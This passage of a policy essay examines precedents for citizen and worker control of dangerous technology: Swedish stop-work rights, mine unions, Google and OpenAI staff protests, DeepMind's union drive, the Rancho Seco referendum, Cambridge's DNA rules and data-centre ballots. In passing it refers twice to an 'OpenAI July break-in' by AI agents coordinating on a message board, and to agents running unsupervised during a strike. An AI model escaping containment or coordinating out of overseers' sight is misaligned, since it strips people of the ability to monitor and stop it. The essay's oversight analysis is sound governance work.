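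Small first penalties made sense for fishers and herders, too. In some Japanese villages, a watchman who caught someone on the common land out of season might demand only cash and sake. The offender kept their neighbours' goodwill, the forest grew back, and repeat offences brought larger penalties. A collective could respond to the warning signs of an AI accident with similarly graduated penalties. It might issue a warning for a late test report, suspend a training run over missing logs, and dismiss the manager for a second offence. Lenient treatment for those who own up could also encourage staff to report mistakes early.

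Nobody can take back published weights or undo a pandemic, so the members would need a lock that prevents irreversible actions until they agree to open it. Some of the communities Ostrom studied similarly closed a pasture or forest entirely until an agreed date, so any animal or axe there was a visible breach.

Compute is the part of AI most like a fishery, because one person's use leaves less for everyone else. If an unapproved training run took half of a cooperative's shared supercomputer, the members would notice their own work slowing down and would have a selfish reason to complain. But someone running a stolen model on a handful of chips would use too little compute for anyone to notice.

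## Can workers stop unsafe work?

Employees are often the first to notice a hazard, and in some industries they have a legal right to stop the work as well as report the hazard. AI researchers mostly have no such right. They have relied on petitions, resignations and threats to join a rival, and have not always used them to push for caution.

### How a Swedish safety representative halts work

In Sweden, every workplace with at least five employees must have a safety representative, an employee whom the local union normally appoints for three years. A representative who sees a serious and immediate threat to someone's life or health can order the work to stop. *Suspension of work by safety representatives*, guidance from Arbetsmiljöverket, the national work environment authority, explains what happens after such an order.

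If the employer agrees that the work is dangerous, it fixes the problem, and work resumes once the representative accepts that it is safe. The employer doesn't need to notify the authority. If the employer disagrees, it has to call the authority, which normally inspects the workplace that day or the next. The authority then either prohibits the work or lets it resume immediately. Both sides can appeal to an administrative court within three weeks.

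A representative does not have to pay for losses from a stoppage, according to Eurofound's *Substantial damages paid dismissed safety steward*. Colleagues keep their wages during the stoppage if the representative had good reason to order it. Without these protections, few people would risk halting a production line.

Employers referred 112 stops to Arbetsmiljöverket in 2025, up from 76 the year before, and the authority carried out 51 inspections in response. In many of the other cases, it got the two sides to find a solution themselves. Most stops happened in care, education and transport, and the most common reasons were violence or threats and poor indoor conditions. The authority's figures do not give the share of stops that it upheld, and they leave out stops that the employer accepted, so nobody can work out a success rate from them.

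Sweden had about 96,000 union-appointed representatives in 2023, according to Arbetsmiljöverket's *Återrapportering av regeringsuppdraget om att fler ska vilja engagera sig som skyddsombud* (2024). There is roughly one disputed stop a year for every 860 of them. Employers may fix most hazards before anyone has to order a stop, or representatives may be afraid to use the power. In focus groups for the 2024 report, union officials said that insecure jobs and fear of conflict with managers and colleagues put people off the role. Still, the low number suggests that workers rarely abuse the right, which would be employers' main worry.

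Representatives more often use a slower procedure, in which they ask the employer to deal with a hazard and go to the authority if the answer doesn't satisfy them. They did this 469 times in 2025. The legal scholar Maria Steinberg reviewed 200 such requests for research published in 2004, and recalls in Norstedts Juridik's *Det är krig säger chefen till skyddsombudet* that representatives had some influence in more than 90% of them. That influence could be quite minor, and the research is old, but it suggests that employers take a complaint more seriously when an outside body can rule on it.

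The Swedish right covers immediate danger to people at work, so it would not do much about a dangerous AI model. A representative could stop technicians from working next to a live cable in a data centre, but probably could not stop the training of a model that might help somebody make a weapon, because that model endangers strangers, perhaps months later.

British law is broader in one respect. An employer may not dismiss someone for taking appropriate steps to protect "other persons" from a danger that the employee reasonably believes to be serious and imminent. In 1999 an appeal tribunal held that these other persons can include the public, in the case of a chef who refused to cook chicken he considered unfit to eat. But the law protects only the chef's job, so the restaurant could still have asked somebody else to cook the chicken.

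A legislature could combine the two by letting an elected representative at an AI developer pause a test or release that endangers outsiders, and requiring a regulator to review the decision within a day. A pause could have prevented OpenAI's July break-in if someone had noticed the agents' message board in time. The regulator would have a harder job than a Swedish inspector, who can see that a machine has no guard, because nobody can establish overnight whether a model is safe. But the regulator could quickly check something simpler, such as whether the company had run the tests that its own safety framework requires.

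### Do unions make dangerous work safer?

The best evidence that organised workers prevent accidents comes from American coal mines. The United Mine Workers of America's national contract has long included a clause resembling the Swedish right. If a mine's union safety committee believes miners are in imminent danger and recommends removing them from an area, the company must do so.

In *Coal Mine Safety* (2013), the Stanford law professor Alison Morantz compared unionised and non-union underground coal mines between 1993 and 2010, using the injury reports that mines must file with the federal government. After adjusting for differences such as a mine's size and age, she found that unionised mines had 14% to 32% fewer traumatic injuries and 29% to 83% fewer deaths. The range for deaths is wide because they are rare.

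Unionised mines also reported more injuries in total. Morantz attributes this to non-union mines leaving out more of the minor ones, since a strained back is much easier to hide than an amputation. The study therefore relies on traumatic injuries and deaths. If this explanation is right, unions also improved the records, and the AI company that discloses the most incidents may not be the most dangerous.

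Morantz could not assign unions to mines at random, so mines that kept their union may have been safer for some other reason. Earlier studies of the 1970s and 1980s had found no such benefit. The results are still large enough to take seriously, at least for miners, whose own lives depend on the mine being safe. An AI researcher who helps release a dangerous model, by contrast, faces roughly the same risk as everyone else and may get rich if the release goes well.

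### Do worker directors change companies?

Workers can also gain influence through seats on the company's board. Germany has for decades required many companies to give workers seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the managers. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), the economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining used an abrupt change in the law to study the effects.

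Until August 1994, workers elected a third of the supervisory board in nearly all German stock corporations. A reform then exempted new corporations with fewer than 500 employees, while older ones of the same size had to keep their worker directors. The researchers could therefore compare otherwise similar companies founded shortly before and shortly after the change.

The companies with worker directors invested more and outsourced less of their production. Critics of worker directors had predicted that owners would invest less, for fear that workers would take the returns. The companies did not pay higher wages for similar workers, and there was no clear effect on profits.

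In *Voice at Work* (2021), Jäger, Schoefer and Jarkko Harju found even smaller effects in Finland. A 1991 law gave workers in companies with at least 150 employees the right to be represented in management bodies. Workers were no less likely to quit afterwards, and measures such as health, pay and job security improved slightly at most. Interviews suggested that the representatives helped workers and managers share information but gained little power.

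These studies weaken the objection that worker directors would ruin an AI company, but they give less reason to expect that such directors would slow it down. More investment at a frontier developer would largely mean more chips and data centres, and neither study examined whether worker directors restrain products that endanger outsiders. Workers with a third of the seats also can't win a vote alone. Even in German companies with more than 2,000 employees, where workers elect half the supervisory board, shareholders can choose the chair, who has a second vote to break ties.

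Worker directors might be most useful for hearing about problems that managers don't report to the board. If managers at an AI company didn't tell the board about a worrying test, the people who ran it could tell a director they had elected.

### From Maven to "any lawful purpose"

The best-known employee victory over an AI project was at Google. In 2018, staff learned that the company was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands signed a petition and several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles that included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

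Maven continued without Google. It has reportedly helped choose targets in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. Google's employees had changed what their own company did, but other contractors were free to take the work.

Google removed the pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. In April 2026, it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and about 1,000 had signed by early May. This time the company told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, asked current and former employees what had changed.

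An engineer who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened employees' position, and that companies now believe AI may be able to replace engineers. Google had also learned from 2018. It closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, so employees found it harder to organise. A DeepMind researcher said that some colleagues had never heard of the letter, because the company had not clearly told staff about the contract. (Google DeepMind is the London-based laboratory that develops Gemini.)

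Protesting had become riskier too. HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* reports that in 2024 Google fired American employees who protested against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

The Pentagon contract says that Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, reads the contract as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that prevent the government from doing something lawful. If he is right, Google's staff could build an excellent safeguard and then have to remove it at the government's request.

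OpenAI's employees had a little more success that spring. OpenAI accepted similar terms from the Pentagon after Anthropic had refused them, and faced dissent from staff, a customer boycott and the resignation of at least one senior employee. Sam Altman apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Bullock thinks the contract seems to rule out certain kinds of domestic surveillance, based on the portion OpenAI has published. The customer boycott may have mattered as much as the staff's dissent. Google's contract attracted less attention, partly because people had already had this argument about OpenAI.

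Another objection is that a few hundred well-paid engineers, with no public mandate, would be deciding what an elected government may do with AI. Another group of engineers could use the same pressure to remove a safeguard that most people want. The engineers can reply that they are refusing to do something themselves, and that the government can look for another supplier. That is a good defence of an individual's right to refuse, but a weaker one of a veto over the whole company, especially if only a few companies can supply what the government needs.

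### When OpenAI's staff overruled the board

OpenAI's employees used their power against the company's overseers in November 2023. The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman on a Friday, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. By the following week, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter telling the directors to reinstate Altman and resign. They said they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had offered all of them jobs. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. The board gave in and reinstated Altman, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

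The staff had a strong financial reason to want Altman back. OpenAI paid them partly in units that worked much like stock and entitled them to a share of future profits. They could not sell these on an exchange, so they depended on occasional sales that the company arranged. When the board dismissed Altman, investors led by Thrive Capital were planning to buy employees' units at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year. The dismissal put the sale in doubt, and a mass departure might have made the units worthless. The sale went ahead after Altman returned.

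Nobody knows how many employees signed the letter for the money. The board never gave staff a detailed reason for dismissing Altman, and the letter accused the directors of jeopardising the company's mission as well as its business. Some employees admired Altman, and others may have signed because everyone around them had. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed him, later said staff had been made to believe that OpenAI would collapse unless he returned.

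Accounts differ on how far safety figured in Altman's dismissal, so the staff's response can't simply be called a revolt against a safeguard. Toner said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. But a law firm that OpenAI hired to review the events concluded in 2024 that the board had not acted over concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The episode does show that a board with the legal power to dismiss a chief executive may be unable to use it if the staff can leave together for a rival.

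The public directors in Bernie Sanders's plan would face the same problem. If they tried to replace a chief executive who insisted on releasing a dangerous model, they would need to persuade the staff as well as win the vote. Paying employees mostly in cash could help, because they would lose less from a delayed release than employees waiting to sell shares. A worker cooperative would not necessarily solve the problem, since its members also share the profits.

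Companies can also use shares to keep workers silent. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements let it threaten to cancel the equity units of former employees who criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists revealed it.

### DeepMind's union drive

Some DeepMind employees now want a permanent organisation, so that they don't have to start again with each petition. In May 2026 they asked Google to recognise two trade unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, as representatives of about 1,000 staff connected with the London office. If Google agrees, these would be the first recognised unions at a frontier developer.

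Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026) reports that the workers want Google to stop the Israeli and US militaries from using its AI and to restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance. They also want an independent ethics body and a right for each employee to refuse work on moral grounds. One researcher hoped a union might win staff a place in the reviews that precede a model's deployment, or even a seat on the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

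The ethics body and the right to refuse could help against many kinds of danger. The other demands mostly concern how governments use AI, rather than accidents or catastrophic misuse by criminals. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind researcher who helped organise the union drive and resigned in October, argues that attention to "rogue" models lets managers avoid responsibility for choices they are making now.

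Google declined on 20 May to recognise the unions but offered to meet them through Acas, the public body that mediates in British labour disputes (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). The talks failed, and on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can order a ballot and make the result binding on the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a report in WIRED, the CWU accused management of treating the talks as a box-ticking exercise. Google said it had acted in good faith throughout.

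The committee must first decide whether the unions have enough support to justify a ballot, and at the start of December there was still no date for one. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, says the union would represent 1,200 staff and that a simple majority of those voting would be enough.

The unions may not get that majority. In May, 98% of voters backed the request for recognition, but only existing CWU members could vote. A ballot of the whole workforce can produce a very different result. In November, staff at the British studios of the games company Rockstar voted 75.3% against union recognition, on a turnout of 93.2% (Inquisitr, *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition*, 2026).

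### Pay, hours and holidays

Even a union that won the ballot might have no legal right to discuss the contracts that led people to join it. When the Central Arbitration Committee imposes recognition on a British employer, the employer must negotiate over pay, hours and holidays but can refuse to discuss other subjects. LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* says that business strategy and corporate governance appear to be out of scope, and Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is relying on this argument.

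Google would have to bargain with the union over salaries, but it could refuse to discuss business strategy, such as whether to sell Gemini to the Pentagon or release a model before testing is complete. Even on salaries, the law would require Google to negotiate but not to agree to a pay rise.

The limits also affect strikes. British law shields a union from being sued over a strike only if the dispute is mainly about certain subjects, such as terms and conditions of employment. If DeepMind's staff walked out just to stop a release, Google might persuade a court that the strike was unlawful and recover some of its losses from the union.

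The right to refuse work on moral grounds is probably the demand that fits the law best, because it concerns what an employer can require of an employee. If everyone who could remove Gemini's safeguards for a military customer had this right and used it, Google would have to hire people willing to do the work or leave the safeguards in place, and the union would not have to bargain over the military contract itself. But if one qualified person were willing, the refusals would make no difference.

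Unions could also improve safety by bargaining over pay. A union might ask Google to replace part of its staff's shares with cash, or to protect bonuses when a team delays a launch to finish testing. Both demands are plainly about pay, and both would reduce the kind of financial pressure that OpenAI's staff faced in 2023.

Staff can also act without a recognised union. Computer Weekly reports that DeepMind employees were considering "research strikes", in which they would keep working but avoid anything likely to improve products such as Gemini significantly. Managers might find this hard to detect, because it is difficult to tell a researcher who is holding back from one who has run out of ideas. A research strike would still probably breach their contracts. Liguori stopped work alone the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday, and now thinks that the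 staff should have gone on strike together.

### What if AI does the research?

A strike works by withholding labor the company needs, and AI could soon do much of researchers' work. The Maven veteran and the DeepMind researcher whom Nolan interviewed both thought automation was already making protest harder. If a model could replace all of a company's researchers, as in Anthropic's threshold for automated research, the researchers would have very little left to withhold when the models were more dangerous than ever.

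How quickly staff lose the power to stop unsafe work depends on whether AI can work without them. If researchers do half of a laboratory's work and AI agents do the rest, a strike by half the researchers cuts output by a quarter, provided the agents carry on alone. Once the agents do nine-tenths of the work, the same strike cuts output by only 5%. But if a researcher has to check every result before anyone can use it, and the researchers still working have no spare time, the strike still halves usable output, however much the agents produce.

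Steinhorn's interviewees believe the London researchers are still hard to replace. Steinhorn writes for a pro-union newsletter and spoke to supporters of the drive, but some of the evidence is persuasive. DeepMind has not laid anyone off in years and worries about losing people. The technology also changes so fast that new recruits' training may be out of date by the time they finish it. Liguori argues that models such as Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT need continuous maintenance, so the companies could not withstand a strike.

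As automation spreads, a few people with rare skills may remain essential, and each would then have more power than any single researcher has today. But a company could concentrate on keeping them happy, and they would probably own many shares. Twenty people are also easier to win over than a thousand, and much less likely to include someone who objects.

A strike could also make an automated laboratory more dangerous. If the people who supervise the AI agents walked out and the company kept the agents running, fewer people would be there to notice a repeat of OpenAI's July break-in. Strikers would need a way to pause the agents before walking out, which is a reason for workers to ask for a stop-work right as well as a union.

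Some of DeepMind's organisers want to unionise now, before the company can say that AI has made them replaceable. If they won a right to pause a test or refuse a task, they could keep it even after losing their bargaining power, as long as the agreement was hard to cancel. British law presumes that an agreement between a union and an employer is not legally enforceable unless it says in writing that it is, so the organisers would also need to secure that clause.

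## When have citizens halted or regulated a dangerous technology themselves?

Researchers may lose their power to strike as AI takes over their work, but citizens can vote on what a company does even if it doesn't need their labor. In June 1989, the customers who owned the electric utility in Sacramento, California, voted to close its nuclear plant, Rancho Seco. It was the first time voters had decided to close a licensed, working nuclear plant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Voters Reject Rancho Seco Nuclear Plant* (1989).

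### A publicly owned plant with a bad record

Customers elect the board of the Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD), which began running the Rancho Seco nuclear plant in 1974. Sabey's *Sacramento Turns Out Rancho Seco* reports more than 100 emergency shutdowns in 14 years. Over its lifetime, the plant produced 38% of the electricity it could have produced at full power, compared with an industry average of 65%.

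The worst accident came on 26 December 1985, when the plant's control system lost power. The reactor shut itself down but cooled too quickly until power came back 26 minutes later. Rapid cooling can crack the steel vessel that holds a reactor's core. The vessel stayed intact. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Loss of integrated control system power and overcooling transient at Rancho Seco* traced the accident to design weaknesses that both SMUD and the commission's staff had largely known about.

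The plant stayed shut for 27 months, and SMUD spent more than $440 million on repairs and replacement power, more than the plant had originally cost. SMUD's credit rating fell almost to junk, and its rates rose by 184% in ten years.

Public ownership may have made Rancho Seco less safe at first. The Los Angeles Times reported that after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a plant of similar design, SMUD tried to prove Rancho Seco's worth by keeping rates low. The federal regulator said SMUD did this by neglecting routine maintenance. SMUD's customers wanted cheap electricity, much as the members of an AI fund might want their yearly payment.

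### Two votes and an attempted sale

In 1987 a campaign group, Sacramentans for Safe Energy, collected 50,000 signatures for a vote on closing the plant. SMUD's elected board refused to hold the vote, and the group had to get a court order. By then the board had delayed the vote from November 1987 to June 1988.

The board also put a rival measure on the ballot after rejecting its general manager's advice to abandon the plant, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Utility Board Moves to Let Voters Decide Fate of Rancho Seco Plant*. This measure gave the plant a trial of about 18 months, followed by another vote. It also required SMUD to close the plant if output fell below 50% of capacity for four months in a row after the end of 1988. Voters voted on each measure separately, and 51.7% supported the trial while 49.6% supported immediate closure.

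The plant ran well that summer, so the board moved the second vote forward to June 1989. But in December a valve failed and a steam generator boiled dry. A later breakdown stopped the plant for 41 days. SMUD blamed a contractor before disciplining 20 of its own employees. The plant ran at about 40% of capacity during the trial, although its supporters had promised 70%.

On 6 June 1989, 53.4% of voters refused to let SMUD keep running the plant, on a turnout of about 40%, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Sacramento Voters Shut Down Nuclear Plant*. The plant's defenders spent about $1 million and its opponents about $250,000.

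The opponents had campaigned mainly on cost because they thought fear of an accident would never win them a majority. In their own polls, most people in Sacramento supported nuclear power in principle. The result is good evidence that owners will close a dangerous plant that is also losing them money, but much weaker evidence about whether they would give up a dangerous AI model that was making them rich.

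Newspapers disagreed about whether the vote legally bound SMUD, but most of its directors had promised to obey it. The ballot wording barred only SMUD from running the plant, and the board's president still hoped to sell it. He had said in April that he would rather sell it for one dollar than see it closed. The campaigners prepared another lawsuit. In September the board rejected a $250 million offer from a group led by Quadrex, a company that had never operated a nuclear plant. Soon afterwards, the plant reached four months without any output, which triggered the automatic limit.

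An AI collective could learn from both episodes. If it voted to withdraw a model, it would also have to forbid selling the weights, because a buyer could run the model. If members agreed in advance on a limit, such as a maximum number of serious failures during a trial, managers would have less room to argue later.

### What replaced the power

SMUD began shutting the reactor down the next day and had removed its fuel by December. Dismantling the plant took until 2008 and cost about $499 million, according to *Rancho Seco*, a short history of the site. CapRadio's *Thirty Years After Sacramento Voted To Shut It Down* (2019) reported that the spent fuel was still at the site because the United States had no permanent place to store it.

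At first SMUD bought electricity from other utilities, which had a surplus because California had encouraged private companies to build wind, solar, geothermal and other power stations in the 1980s. The Results Center's *Sacramento Municipal Utility District* (1994) reports that SMUD was buying 71% of its supply by 1993. SMUD also paid customers to use less. Its yearly spending on energy savings rose from about $8 million in 1989 to $38 million in 1991, and it collected 63,000 old refrigerators and planted 109,000 trees to shade houses.

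SMUD did not raise rates again between January 1990 and the 1994 report, although opponents of closure had warned of sharp increases. Their warning of more air pollution had some merit, since SMUD later built a large gas-fired plant on the same land.

Ownership also gave Sacramento's voters a legal advantage, which I think is the strongest argument for ownership in this case. In 1983 the US Supreme Court ruled that only the federal government may regulate the radiation hazards of nuclear plants, although states may refuse to allow new plants for economic reasons. A state law closing Rancho Seco as unsafe could therefore have been challenged in court, but an owner can close its own plant for any reason. Similarly, if Congress overrode state laws on AI safety, a public owner could still withdraw its own model.

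### Votes that failed, or that governments ignored

Sacramento's referendum was an exception. *Ranch Seco* (1989), an article in the journal Energy Economist, counts fifteen earlier American referendums on nuclear power that had the opposite result.

Maine's voters refused three times to close the Maine Yankee nuclear plant, with about 59% voting to keep it in 1980, 56% in 1982 and 59% in 1987. These votes were on proposed laws, so a lack of legal force can't explain the results. The Los Angeles Times described earlier votes of this kind as merely advisory. The plant belonged to private utilities, ran fairly reliably and supplied cheap power.

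Voters had judged Maine Yankee by its price and reliability, but the plant also had a problem they could not see. In 1995 an anonymous letter from somebody with inside knowledge alleged that the plant's engineers had knowingly used faulty calculations for its emergency cooling system. The federal regulator limited the plant's output and found further defects, and the owners closed it in 1997 rather than pay for repairs.

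In November 1978, Austria's government asked the public whether to switch on the Zwentendorf nuclear plant, which was finished but had never run. About 50.5% voted no, a margin of roughly 30,000 votes. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some people probably voted against him rather than the reactor. Parliament still banned nuclear power stations the following month, and the plant never operated. Austria later built a coal-fired power station nearby, which had its own dangers.

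After a 1980 referendum, Sweden's parliament decided to phase out nuclear power by 2010. But in 2010 the country still had ten working reactors, and parliament voted to let companies replace old reactors with new ones. A thirty-year plan to close every plant is much easier to abandon than a vote to close one plant next week.

### How Cambridge's residents learned the science

The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, regulated laboratories it did not own. In the 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared an altered microbe might escape and spread disease. In 1976 Harvard was planning a laboratory for this work at P3, the second-strictest of four levels of physical containment.

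The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had long enjoyed quarrelling with Harvard. At a public hearing in June he told the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room were laypeople, according to MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976). In July the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month halt to P3 and P4 experiments (Science for the People's *Current Opinion*). The council extended the halt until it had written permanent rules.

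The council also wanted a review board to study the risk. In a letter published by the City of Cambridge (1976), James Sullivan, the city manager, explained that he had picked residents from different walks of life, including a nurse, a structural engineer, a nun and a former mayor. He had rejected a board of scientists because scientists were already divided, and he could hardly find one without a fixed opinion. He had also rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral residents, because the supporters and opponents would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. One of the members he chose was a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases. Unlike the members of a citizens' assembly, the board's members were not a random sample.

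Cambridge Day (2026) reports that the board met twice a week for four months and worked like a jury, hearing both sides. It could hire consultants and ask Harvard and MIT for laboratory plans and reports from their safety committees. It unanimously recommended allowing P3 research under strict conditions.

Scientists on both sides praised the board's work. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* quotes George Wald, who opposed the research, commending the board's "sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, who supported it, had one reservation, that the conditions for P3 work would have been strict enough for P4.

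In February 1977 the council turned the recommendations into law by 9 votes to 0, after rejecting Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made every laboratory in the city follow the federal guidelines, which otherwise bound only researchers with federal grants. It added several requirements:

- P3 experiments had to use weakened bacteria that rarely survive outside a laboratory.
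- Institutions had to train their staff, check whether experimental bacteria were living in workers' intestines, and report unusual illnesses to the city.
- Each institution's safety committee had to include a technician and a local resident from outside the institution.
- Nobody could do P4 experiments in Cambridge at all.

A violator faced a fine of $200 a day, which Harvard could easily have paid, but the city's health commissioner could also close the laboratory.

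### Did anyone enforce the rules?

A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee was supposed to review experiments and visit laboratories. Dahl (1977) reported in *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* that it was still taking advice on how to monitor them ten months after the vote. By 1979 the committee had lost so many members that its chair warned it could no longer enforce anything.

The city had also repealed the rules by accident. Scheffler (2025) found in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that a 1978 ordinance had cancelled them, and that this came to light only in 1980, when the biotechnology company Biogen asked about opening a laboratory.

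Harvard and MIT had good reason to be careful anyway, because their federal grants depended on following the federal guidelines. The city's extra restrictions still had some effect while they lasted. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that Cambridge had forbidden work the federal guidelines allowed. Harvard's Walter Gilbert took important cloning experiments to Porton Down, a British biological warfare laboratory. Barbara Ackermann, a councillor who supported the rules, had warned that if the city banned the research altogether, scientists would do it "in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town (Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*).

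Companies came to prefer Cambridge's rules to having none. Biogen's managers worried that neighbouring cities without rules might suddenly ban the work, whereas Cambridge had already settled the argument. Biogen helped the city write a new version in 1981, accepting inspections and health monitoring but resisting a full annual public review of its permit. The following year one of its technicians poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink, and the company's president had to answer to city officials. Today 130 biotechnology companies hold permits in Cambridge.

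Cambridge's rules mattered less to Biogen than the city's location. The company's advisers insisted on being close to Harvard and MIT, which gave the city some bargaining power. San Francisco may have similar power over OpenAI and Anthropic, which have their headquarters there and rely on researchers who live nearby.

The Cambridge case suggests that laypeople can write sensible technical rules, but it is weaker evidence that such rules prevent disasters. Nobody has linked recombinant DNA research to a public health crisis, even in places with weaker rules, so the danger was probably smaller than people had feared.

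### Voters against data centres

Local governments have recently used similar powers against the data centres that train and run AI. In August 2025 St. Charles, Missouri, began a one-year pause on applications for new ones, and other places followed.

The largest test came on 3 November 2026, when voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens rather than officials initiated more than half of the measures, and cites a campaign group's estimate that technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1.

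Few of the measures were complete bans. Despite its headline, The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) counts at least six places that voted to ban construction. Urbana and Hubbard in Ohio passed bans with 76% and 77% of the vote (Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*). Elsewhere, voters required public approval for new projects, paused construction for as little as 180 days, or limited how much electricity a data centre could use. A Kansas measure places a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it.

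The industry's one victory was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people. Applied Digital was already building a $3 billion data centre there, and residents had learned of it about three weeks before the town council approved it. Freedom Bunker's *Out Of 45 Data Center Votes Across America* (2026), which draws on reporting by Fortune, says that 325 of 430 voters rejected a proposal to require independent reviews and public hearings for large projects. Local business groups had warned that the proposal would raise taxes.

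It is too early to know how many projects November's votes will stop. State law often protects projects that already have approval. The votes could also help companies that already own data centres, which The National Law Review predicts will become more valuable because they will face less new competition.

Earlier refusals had mixed results. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against bringing Project Blue, a large data centre project, into the city, where it would have used city water. The developer kept the site, which lay outside the city limits, and switched to a cooling system that needs much less water. Two months later Microsoft dropped plans for a data centre in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, but it said it would look for another site in the region, so the total amount of computing it planned to build may not have changed.

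These voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, water and pollution, rather than what AI might do. Yet the most common limit on electricity, 25 megawatts, would make it hard to train a frontier model at a single site. That is enough to power roughly 18,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would need more than two years to repeat Grok 4's training. Newer chips would be faster, and a developer could split the work among several sites or go to a town without a limit.

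### Why a model is harder to vote on

Rancho Seco, Zwentendorf and Harvard's laboratory could not move, so anyone could check whether the owner had obeyed the decision. A data centre can't move either, but someone can copy a finished model's weights onto a few portable drives and take them elsewhere. A local vote is therefore most useful before a developer trains the model.

Sacramento's voters could also follow the plant's failures in the newspapers and on their electricity bills. Cambridge's residents could not have seen an escaped microbe, but they knew the research might be dangerous because biologists were arguing about it in public. The review board could then question both sides and ask for the laboratory's plans. AI researchers also argue in public, but a similar board would need test results that companies now keep private.

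Voters in Sacramento and Austria each answered a yes-or-no question about one nuclear plant. AI developers release new models and change their safeguards several times a year, too often for voters to keep up. Cambridge handled a changing technology by writing general rules and appointing a committee to apply them, but the committee nearly collapsed once public interest faded.

All three places also had clear legal authority. Sacramento's voters owned the plant, Austria's parliament could pass a national law, and Cambridge had broad powers to protect public health. In the 1980s Massachusetts' highest court upheld another Cambridge rule, even though it stopped a company from testing toxic chemicals for the US Defense Department. A city might try to use similar powers to forbid certain AI experiments as well as the buildings that house them, though it would have to show a danger to its own residents,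 and Congress could override it.

Closing Rancho Seco protected Sacramento from an accident there, regardless of what other utilities did with their reactors, but stopping one dangerous AI model would not protect a city from a rival developer's model.

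## Are dangerous industries safer under public or mutual ownership?

Supporters and critics of public ownership can both cite the Rancho Seco nuclear plant, because Sacramento's public utility skimped on maintenance there to keep bills low, and its customers later voted to close it. Researchers have compared much larger numbers of public, private and customer-owned organisations that do the same risky work. In the United States, public agencies break environmental law somewhat more often than companies do, but customer-owned savings institutions fail much less often than shareholder-owned ones.

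### Do public agencies obey safety law?

American governments own hundreds of power plants and hospitals and most of the larger water utilities, all of which must obey the same environmental laws as private ones. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) uses federal records to compare public and private facilities. It covers 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. The comparison adjusts for differences such as size, earlier violations, local poverty and state.

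| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking an air pollution rule | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Becoming a "high-priority" air violator | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations at water utilities | 14% more | Yes |
| Monitoring violations at water utilities | 29% more | Yes |
| Any punishment for an air violation | 1% less likely | No |
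| A fine for an air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action over a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

The differences are small in absolute terms. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals broke an air rule in a given year, and public ownership added roughly one percentage point. The largest gap was in monitoring violations, where a utility tests its water too rarely or reports the results late. These violations depend more on management than on how clean the local river is, and they are the closest equivalent to an AI developer skipping a safety test.

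The comparison can't prove that ownership caused the violations. A public hospital may have an older building or a tighter budget than a private one nearby, and adjusting for local poverty only partly corrects for this. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the air pollution comparison to every kind of large facility, the gap was no longer statistically significant. In an earlier study of water utilities, from 2008, Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded that ownership made little difference, although Konisky and Teodoro point to several differences in the study's results.

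### Why regulators go easy on other officials

Konisky and Teodoro think public managers find it harder to pay for compliance. A private utility can usually pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, while a public manager has to persuade elected officials to raise rates or taxes.

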